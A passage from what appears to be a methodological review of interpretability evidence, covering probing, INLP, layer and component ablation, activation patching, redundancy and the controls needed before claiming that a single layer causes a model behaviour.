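On parity, INLP reverses the conclusion from single deletions. Deleting one direction from Mamba-130M's last layer had removed only 0.02% of its accuracy above chance, which would have suggested the model didn't use the readable signal. The bracket results are less clear, particularly for Pythia, because deleting 256 random directions, a third of the state, already hurt performance a lot.

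These losses are averages over four training runs that differed widely, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity. Jiang also removed at most 256 directions, and only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance within that limit, so complete removal might cause larger losses.

### What INLP misses and what else it removes

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) points out that INLP may remove only the information that lets a linear probe do well. This can matter, as it did in one of Jiang's four-layer Mamba models. Deleting 23 directions from its last layer left parity almost unreadable (a new probe scored 0.514, where chance is 0.5), yet the model solved the task as well as before. Only the final normalisation and the output step follow that layer. Normalisation is nonlinear, so it may have made the answer readable again.

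INLP can also remove information beyond the property it targets. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the correct labels back as an extra input and retraining its output step. Accuracy returned to 97.3% for the 12 parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the deletion had removed other useful information there.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* that two other methods, mean projection and LEACE, are more selective. Mean projection deletes the direction between the average states of the classes. In the two-copy example, these averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so one deletion along the diagonal removes both copies. LEACE calculates the smallest change that prevents any linear probe from reading the property.

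Later layers can rebuild a property even after it has been cleanly removed from an earlier one. They can recover it from traces that a linear probe misses or, if the experimenter altered only one position, from other positions. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. After removal from a layer in the second half, they scored 17 to 46 points below. A small loss after an early removal may therefore mean that the model recovered the property and then used it.

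### When the most readable layer is not the most damaging one

Jiang also deleted the probe's direction at each layer of the pretrained models in turn. On the bracket task, the damage peaked at an earlier layer than probe accuracy did:

| Model | Most readable layer | Loss there | Most damaging layer | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (layers 0–11) | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M (layers 0–23) | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
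| Mamba-130M (layers 0–23) | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

The gap in Pythia-160M is less striking than it looks, because probe accuracy was close to its maximum from layer 6 onward and only slightly higher at layer 11. If we instead choose the first layer within half a point of the maximum, as Jiang does elsewhere, we get a layer between 6 and 10, depending on the training run. That range includes the layer where deletion did the most damage. On parity, probe accuracy and damage both peaked at layer 11. The losses also varied a lot between runs, and by Jiang's own argument a single deletion measures sensitivity to one direction, not the need for the property.

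The fall in Mamba from 46.3% at layer 19 to 0.7% at layer 23 is harder to dismiss, because the bracket count was most readable at layer 23, the last layer, and no later layer could have compensated for deleting it there. The output step must have been using other directions in the same state.

BERT shows a similar gap with the more thorough INLP test. When BERT had to fill in masked words, probes could read the 12 parts of speech accurately only toward the last layers. But removing part-of-speech information hurt BERT's predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, the final layer.

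Probes can also rely on different features from the ones the model uses, even within one layer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the state into features, then ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and once by how sensitive the model's true/false margin was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

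Removing shared features changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When the features were chosen on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the difference shrank to 12.2% for shared features against 8.5% for probe-only features. Some difference is expected because the shared features were selected partly for their effect on the margin. A more telling result is that removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones, yet changed fewer answers.

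Models also differ in how much the information that can be read from them influences their predictions. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), relations such as which category a word belongs to were readable in all four models tested. But in Qwen3 14B, the directions encoding these relations often had little influence on the model's word predictions.

### Redundancy for a classifier and for the model

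A signal can be redundant for someone reading a model's states but not for the model itself. Suppose layer 10 writes a signal that stays in the residual stream through layers 11 and 12. A classifier that receives one number from the state after each of these three layers loses nothing if we leave out the number from layer 10. But if we delete layer 10's contribution while the model runs, the signal disappears from all three states.

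In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect whether a passage in the prompt had been part of the model's training data. They ran each model with and without the passage and compared the states at the last token. At each selected layer, they reduced the difference to one number, and the classifier took these numbers as input.

For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.930, where 0.5 is chance. Leaving any one layer's number out of the classifier's inputs lowered the AUC by at most 0.006, and by even less in three other models. The language model itself ran unchanged throughout. Yu and colleagues describe the result as redundant encoding, but note that it concerns the classifier's inputs and not causal necessity in the model.

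Adding random noise to the model's states gave very different results. A small amount of noise at layer 6 of the same Qwen model lowered the AUC from 0.948 to 0.648, because the disturbance carried through to later layers. The same amount at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B lowered it only from 0.957 to 0.956.

Yu and colleagues suggest that Llama spreads the signal over several late layers, since adding noise to layers 25 to 31 together lowered the AUC by 0.021. But that noise was five times as strong as in their original test. At the original strength, adding noise to all seven layers lowered the AUC by 0.001, no more than adding it to layer 28 alone. These results also measure only a classifier's performance. Yu and colleagues did not test whether the noise changed the model's answers, so the experiment can't show which layers the model relies on.

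### When many units share one direction

In the two-copy example, deleting one direction fails because the copies lie along different directions. When many units write along the same direction, deleting that direction removes all their copies at once, while deleting a single unit has very little effect. If ten neurons each add 0.3 to the margin along one direction, deleting one neuron lowers the margin from 3.0 to 2.7, and deleting the direction lowers it to 0. Deleting all ten neurons together would also reveal their importance, but the experimenter would have to find them first.

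Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, studied a 125-million-parameter language model in which some feed-forward units explicitly compute "A and B" or "A and not B". One unit in layer 0 distinguishes common function words such as "the" from content words. Removing its output, or flipping one of its two inputs, changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, but deleting the corresponding direction from the layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as deleting a random direction. For a unit that marks sentence boundaries, the factor was 228.

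Such ratios can be large even when the absolute loss is modest, because the loss from a random direction may be close to zero. The result also comes from the first layer of an unusual model, so it is an example of the pattern but not evidence of how common the pattern is in late layers.

Jiang describes a similar case in the small transformer trained on brackets. The four attention heads in layer 0 spread their attention in almost the same way, which suggests that no single head is essential, though Jiang did not remove them one at a time. Deleting 32 directions that encode the bracket count from the state after that layer reduced the model's accuracy above chance by 83%, compared with 4% for 32 random directions.

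Such a deletion at a deeper layer would not show which layer had supplied the count, because the state there also includes the output of earlier layers.

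## What evidence would support a single-layer causal claim

The claim "Layer 24 makes the model follow planted instructions" can mean several things. Each version of the claim needs its own experiment, and only the strongest version excludes other layers.

### Five claims in order of strength

| Claim about layer 24 | Experiment | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The property is readable there | Train a probe on the state after layer 24 and test it on new prompts | The model never uses the property, or an earlier layer wrote it |
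| The layer contributes directly | Replace the layer's own output and freeze everything after it | The running model does almost as well without the layer |
| The layer is necessary in the running model | Make the same replacement and let later layers recompute | Other layers are necessary too |
| The layer is sufficient on a stated background | Restore the layer's own output in a named corrupted run | Restoring another layer works just as well |
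| The layer alone does the job | Pass the tests of necessity and sufficiency, then show that no other layer or group of layers can do the same | The result may differ on other prompts |

"Alone" means that no other layer makes the same contribution, whether or not layer 24 is present. It can't mean that the other layers do nothing, because layer 24 computes its output from a state that earlier layers produced.

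The claims are ordered by how much each one rules out, but a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. For example, a layer can be necessary without directly affecting the answer if only a later layer uses its output.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using refusal as an example. If a probe can predict from a layer's activity whether the model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable there, but the layer may not compute it. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the activity affects refusal under the tested conditions, but this doesn't show that it is the only refusal mechanism.

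Papers often leave out the assumptions that connect their experiments to their causal claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers and found that none had a section stating these assumptions. They ask researchers to say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, stress-test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed. For a claim based on removing one layer, the assumption that most needs testing is that later layers don't compensate for the loss.

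### An invented case

The following numbers are invented. A model has a margin of 4.0 for the right answer, and an experimenter removes layers 24 and 26, separately and together:

| Run | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 4.0 | |
| Without layer 24 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Without layer 24, later layers frozen | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Without layer 26 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Without layers 24 and 26 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
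| Without a matched pair of other layers, on average | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The two single losses sum to 0.6, while the joint loss is 2.8, so the interaction is 2.2. (The direct loss from layer 24 is also 2.2, by coincidence.) Removing layer 26 causes a loss of 0.2 when layer 24 is in place and 3.6 − 1.2 = 2.4 when layer 24 is gone.

On the tested prompts and with this replacement value, the results permit these claims:

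- Layer 24's output directly adds 2.2 more to the margin than its replacement does.
- The model doesn't need layer 24 to get the answer right, and removing it costs only 0.4.
- Later parts of the model make up for 1.8 of the 2.2.
- Layers 24 and 26 matter together far more than their separate losses suggest, and more than an average matched pair.

These results don't show that layer 24 alone produces the answer, or that it is irrelevant. Layers 24 and 26 together don't account for the whole margin, since 1.2 remains without them. Nobody restored layer 24 in a corrupted run, so its sufficiency is untested, and nobody trained a probe, so the results don't show what information the layer carries.

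These results also don't yet show that layer 26 is a backup. Its output may have changed when layer 24 was removed, or the same output may have become more important. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter needs one more run, with layer 24 removed and only layer 26 frozen at its output from the intact model. If the margin falls to 1.4, layer 26 normally makes up for the loss by changing its output. If the margin stays at 3.6, the change in output wasn't what made up for the loss, and layer 26's ordinary output must matter more once layer 24 is gone.

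### Whether an effect carries over

The extra run is part of a general test that Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) propose in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*. If patching a component changes the margin by 0.5, researchers often reuse that number when they describe the rest of the mechanism. This assumes the component would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier component changed. Patching one component at a time generally can't test this assumption.

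In a small example, component A feeds component B, and their outputs, a and b, are both 0 in the intact run. When A changes, B recomputes its output as b = a/2. One hypothesis is that the margin is a + b. A rival hypothesis adds an interaction term, a(b − a/2), to that sum.

| Run | a | b | First hypothesis | Rival hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
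| Patch B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A, hold B at its intact output | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Patch A and B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

The two hypotheses predict the same results for the ordinary experiments, which are the first three rows, but different results for the last two. Under the first hypothesis, patching B adds 3 whether or not A has changed, whereas under the rival it adds 3 when A is intact and 9 when A has changed.

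The number of such hidden interactions grows with the number of components. A cubic formula in two variables has ten coefficients, and one-at-a-time patching along straight lines can determine only seven combinations of them, which leaves three of the ten (30%) undetermined. With five components, it leaves 40 of 56 (71%) undetermined. These figures apply to idealised linear connections. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, one-at-a-time patching always had some sensitivity to a cubic interaction. But in 171 of those runs, patching both components would have made the interaction predicted by the connection more than ten times as visible, in mean square.

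The direct test takes four runs. Write Y(A, B) for the margin with each component either intact or changed:

contrast = Y(changed, changed) − Y(changed, intact) − Y(intact, changed) + Y(intact, intact)

The contrast is zero when B's effect carries over. In the example, it is 5 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 0 under the first hypothesis and 9 − 0 − 3 + 0 = 6 under the rival. B must stay at its intact output in the second run, so an ordinary patch of A can't replace that run.

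Kadu and colleagues ran this test on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, with four S-inhibition heads as A and the three name movers as B. In the median run, replacing the S-inhibition head's output shifted the name mover's contribution to the margin by 2.62% of its usual amount, as a root-mean-square average over 256 combinations of replacement outputs. The largest single shift in a run was typically 17.4%.

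The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, then registered a replication on 24 new prompts built from eight sentence patterns. The contrast met both size limits in all eight patterns. But the registered comparison with control heads was inconclusive because most of the control contrasts were too close to rounding error. The plan required every criterion to pass, so the researchers still call the result exploratory.

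The small contrast shows that the outputs of the name movers and the S-inhibition heads, once fixed, combine almost additively. It doesn't show that the name movers work independently of the S-inhibition heads, which act mainly by changing where the name movers attend. The experiment overrode that effect by setting the name movers' output directly.

The paper ends with a checklist for patching studies, which in plain terms asks researchers to:

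- fix the competing hypotheses and the measurements before looking at the outputs, and record when they made each choice;
- save the internal states that each intervention reached, since these determine which hypotheses the experiment can separate;
- use the same range of intervention strengths when comparing two designs;
- check any fitted formula against joint runs that it was not fitted to;
- run all four combinations for a carry-over claim, and state the tested states, the tolerated deviation and the rounding error;
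- allow for runs that share a prompt or a source of replacement values, and for differences in variance.

Matching the ranges made a large difference in the paper's data. With unmatched ranges, joint patching seemed to constrain at least one hypothesis less well than one-at-a-time patching in 105 of the 185 runs. After matching, this happened in nine runs.

### Pairs and windows of layers

In the invented case, the experimenter happened to test the right pair of layers. A model with 36 layers has 630 pairs, and testing all of them may not be enough. If any one of three layers is enough to produce the answer, the experimenter will see that they matter only by removing all three, and the model has 7,140 triples.

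Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved a formula that shows what a complete search would have to measure:

joint loss = sum of the single losses + sum of the interactions in every subset of two or more

Three layers have four interactions, while twelve late layers have 4,083, of which 66 involve pairs. An experimenter can test fewer combinations by removing only windows of neighbouring layers. A 36-layer model has 630 windows of two or more layers. Another option is to choose candidates with a score like conditional co-ablation. Both methods can miss a redundant group, and a window that covers two distant layers also removes every layer between them.

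A complete search matters most when removing a single layer reduces the margin only slightly. If removing layer 24 reduced the margin to the level of the corrupted run, no other layer could have compensated for the loss in that experiment. The experimenter would still have to remove and restore the other 35 layers one at a time to check that none of them has the same effect.

A study of wrong signs in mathematics shows what testing a group of layers can add. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, collected solutions in which a model wrote a plus for a minus, or the reverse, in otherwise correct work. They measured the lead of the written sign's logit over the other sign's. In each model they then selected five MLP layers, mostly near the end, and removed the part of each layer's output that lay along a "sign direction". The table gives the resulting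 loss of lead on new problems, where a negative loss means that the lead grew:

| Model and task | Best single layer | Second-best layer | All five layers | Random sets of five, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, integration by parts | 3.46 | 2.62 | 7.09 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, determinants | 1.79 | 1.39 | 4.25 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, determinants | 0.46 | 0.42 | 2.52 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, determinants | 0.52 | 0.38 | 1.24 | −0.49 |
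| Phi-4, determinants | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 2.70 |

Agarwal and colleagues read small single losses and a large joint loss as a sign of redundancy. The joint loss has to be compared with the sum of the single losses, because we would expect any group of useful layers to have a joint loss larger than its best single loss. Qwen fits the redundancy reading. Its five single losses add up to at most 0.46 + 4 × 0.42 = 2.14, so at least 0.38 of the joint loss comes from interaction between the layers. The Llama result on integration by parts, which involves layers 64, 66, 77, 78 and 79 of 80 (counted from zero), is weaker evidence. The two best layers already account for 6.08 of the joint loss of 7.09, and the other three could supply the rest without any redundancy.

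The gap can be much larger in other models. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports that, in small models trained to reverse and sort sequences, removing a group of early components did 14 times the damage that their individual results predicted.

### Random layers and heads as controls

In Phi-4, removing the five chosen layers reduced the lead by 0.19, while removing random sets of five reduced it by 2.70 on average. An experimenter needs the comparison in the last column because, without it, a reader might assume that the sign in Phi-4 is hard to change no matter which layers are removed.

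The opposite mistake is to treat a large drop in performance as special when removing many other components would cause one too. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) reports in an appendix that removing one attention head from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model reduced its accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 68.8% to 1.4%. Three randomly chosen early heads served as controls. Removing the first lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, removing the second raised it by 1.8, and removing the third lowered it by 45.4.

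One random early head alone accounted for a 45-point drop. The target head caused a larger drop, but three controls are too few to show how unusual that is. Mishra draws no conclusion from the test and asks for 10 to 20 random heads from each band of layers. A proper test would also need to check whether the model had lost its ability to reason or only its ability to answer in the expected format.

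Jiang uses a formula that shows how many controls an experimenter needs:

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

The p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1), where N is the number of random controls and k is the number that did at least as much damage as the target. The lowest possible p-value is 0.25 with three controls and 0.09 with ten, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19. Jiang used 500 random directions, which allows a p-value as low as 0.002.

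A single-layer claim allows few comparisons, because a model has few layers. If layer 24 has eleven neighbours at a similar depth, the lowest possible p is 1/12, or 0.083, even if removing layer 24 does the most damage. Pairs offer more comparisons. The ten layers other than 24 and 26 form 45 pairs, so p could be as low as 1/46, or 0.022, though pairs that share a layer aren't independent. In the invented case, the experimenter should report the lowest margin among the matched pairs as well as their average of 3.5, since a single matched pair with a margin of 1.0 would mean that layers 24 and 26 aren't unique.

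Another control compares an intervention with other disturbances of the same size at the same layer. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses this control in a vision model. It can show whether the content of the change matters or only its size, but not whether the layer differs from other layers.

Layer selection also needs a control. If an experimenter searches 36 layers and reports the one with the largest effect, that effect will look impressive partly because it was chosen for being the largest. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) controls for this by repeating the whole selection procedure on data with exchanged labels, then comparing the effect selected from the real data with those selected from the exchanged data. An effect that passes this test is unlikely to come from the search alone. As the paper notes, passing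 doesn't show that the selected set is unique or that it will work in a new setting.

### New prompts, replacement values and doses

Effects measured on the data used to choose the layers often shrink on new data. In Gemma-3-27B, removing the five layers that Agarwal and colleagues chose reduced the lead by 3.62 on the first batch of determinant errors and by 1.24 on the second. For integration by parts, the reduction fell from 2.86 to 0.91. In Llama, the reduction on the same task rose from 4.01 to 7.09, but the two batches had only 22 and 21 errors.

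The replacement value can affect an ablation's result as much as the prompts do, so an experimenter should report the results of zero, mean and resample ablation side by side.

A graded intervention is more informative because it separates the layer's own effect from the response to it. With later layers and normalisation frozen, the margin changes in exact proportion to the change in the layer's output. In the invented example, replacing the output completely lowers the margin by 2.2 with later layers frozen, so moving it halfway must lower the margin by 1.1. If the curve bends when nothing is frozen, the bend must come from later parts of the model, and the gap between the two curves is the self-repair at each step. Ahmad and colleagues used a similar graded scale for the neurons that carried about half of the true/false signal. Applying it to a whole layer would mean moving the entire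 output vector in steps toward its value on a partner prompt.

### Searching for a substitute

If a layer is unique, removing it and searching again should find nothing else that performs the same function. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) ran this kind of test in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, but on connections between components instead of layers. They studied how models choose between living and non-living nouns. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by a word like "storm".

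In GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, they ranked the connections by an estimate of their importance. They then looked for the smallest set that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two prompts when they copied its activity from one run into the other. This share is called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (restored score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

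The sets they found contained between 2% and 13% of the connections. Corrupting only the top 20 connections in an otherwise clean run reduced faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06. As controls, they corrupted 100 other sets of 20 highly ranked connections, as well as neighbouring groups in the ranking. Across all models, the most damaging control left faithfulness at 0.58.

They then removed the whole set and repeated the search on what remained. The best substitute had a faithfulness below 0.001 in every model. When they removed only the top 20, the best substitute reached 0.02 to 0.06.

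Punzo and colleagues conclude that no strong compact backup exists under their method, but they note that redundancy could still be spread over many connections. Their conclusion also calls for caution because one of the most important connections runs from the input to the first MLP, where the difference between the verbs enters the model. If removing that connection keeps the difference out of the rest of the model, later layers can't recover it, however redundant they are. The search for a backup also adds little to the ablation, since removing the top 20 connections had already left almost nothing to recover. A better test of late layers would leave the early layers intact, remove only one late layer, and then search for a backup in the layers after it.

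The study also shows that a claim needs to be tested on new prompts, because a set of connections that is sufficient for one version of a task can fail on a similar one. When both the sentences and the type of noun were changed, the full models still chose correctly 84–94% of the time, but the original sets of connections did so only 5–52% of the time.

### What a null result must show

When removing a layer seems to change nothing, the experiment may simply have been too small to detect the effect. A useful null result gives an upper bound on it. With an average loss of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10, the 95% bound is

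0.05 + 1.645 × 0.10 = 0.21

The experimenter can then say that the loss from removing the layer is probably less than 0.21, but not that it is zero. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) likewise reports the tightest bound its data support. With more than eleven thousand trials in that study, even a trivially small effect could be statistically significant, so a bound was more informative than a significance test in either direction.

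A related number is the smallest effect that the experiment would probably have detected. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) sets it at 2.8 times the standard error (0.28 in the example), a size that the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting. The paper also warns that a bound calculated from the data excludes only effects larger than the bound. To call an effect negligible, researchers have to decide in advance what size would matter.

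The standard error must reflect the number of independent cases. If 100 prompts come from ten sentence patterns with ten names each, they may carry little more information than ten prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 195 measurements from 75 prompts supported a bound when counted individually, but not when grouped by prompt. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers confidence intervals for patching experiments that remain valid when researchers use interim results to decide when to stop.

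An experiment also needs a positive control, meaning an intervention that should have an effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested features of Pythia-160M that represent particular concepts. For each feature, it also removed a direction chosen because it strongly affects the score of the matching word. The test detected the effect of this removal in all cases at layer 8 but in only 79% at layer 4. Failing to detect a feature's effect at layer 4 is therefore weaker evidence that the feature has no effect there.

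Even a tight bound applies only to the quantity the experimenter measured. In the invented case, a total effect measured precisely at 0.4 is compatible with a direct effect of 2.2. To argue that a layer contributes nothing, a researcher also needs a bound on its effect when later layers are frozen.

### Where localised claims have succeeded

Behaviours can still depend more on some parts of a model than on others. In the animacy study, disrupting the top 20 connections did far more damage than disrupting any of the alternatives. Similarly, removing experts from OLMoE's last layer did much more damage than removing them from its early and middle layers.

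*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into small subcomponents. On a prompt that opens an angle bracket, the model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the subcomponents that write the output of layer 1's attention, at one token position, reduced this to 0.015. The layer was therefore necessary on that prompt, and no later layer made up for the loss. But the result depended on the state of the rest of the model. In a reduced version that kept only the relevant subcomponents, the same removal lowered the probability to 0.021 under one method of switching off the others, but left it at about 1 under another.

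In the study of sign errors, subtracting the sign direction at a few late layers of Llama-3.3-70B reversed 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs in new integration problems. Across all five models, random directions of the same size reversed 1 of 923.

The same subtraction also reversed 131 of 138 correct minus signs in Llama's determinant problems, so the direction means "minus" and not "error". In Phi-4, it reversed only 6 of 173 wrong minus signs in determinants, yet 97% of Phi-4's determinant errors peaked in the last quarter of the network, the highest share of any model. Phi-4 favours the sign it writes by a median of 17.8 logits and writes it across about 15 layers. Knowing roughly where a model writes something therefore doesn't show that a change there will alter the answer.

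### Whether a layer is the right unit

A more basic objection to single-layer claims is that the parts of a layer need not share a function. In GPT-2 small, layer 10 (counted from zero) contains head 10.0, which promotes the correct name in the indirect object identification task, and head 10.7, which suppresses it. Removing the layer removes both heads, and their effects partly cancel, so a small total effect could hide two strong, opposite ones.

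Oskin argues that researchers should remove directions instead of units, but that misses any copies of a feature that lie along other directions.

Redundancy also occurs among units smaller than a layer. The features that Munigety removed from GPT-2 small contributed to the answer, but no single one was necessary. The effects of single neurons can be too small to measure. In a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, Mishra estimated the importance of neurons on two halves of the data and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100. The neurons' effects also weren't additive. In 90% of the groups of 100, the effect of removing the whole group had the opposite sign to the sum of the individual effects.

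The right unit to test depends on the claim. An engineer who wants to delete a layer needs to know what happens when the whole layer is removed, but not what its individual heads do. A researcher who says that a layer determines some behavior is making a claim about a mechanism, and has to find the heads, neurons or directions responsible. Naming one layer is accurate if it contains all of them, but if half are two layers later, the researcher has named that layer mostly because they looked there first.
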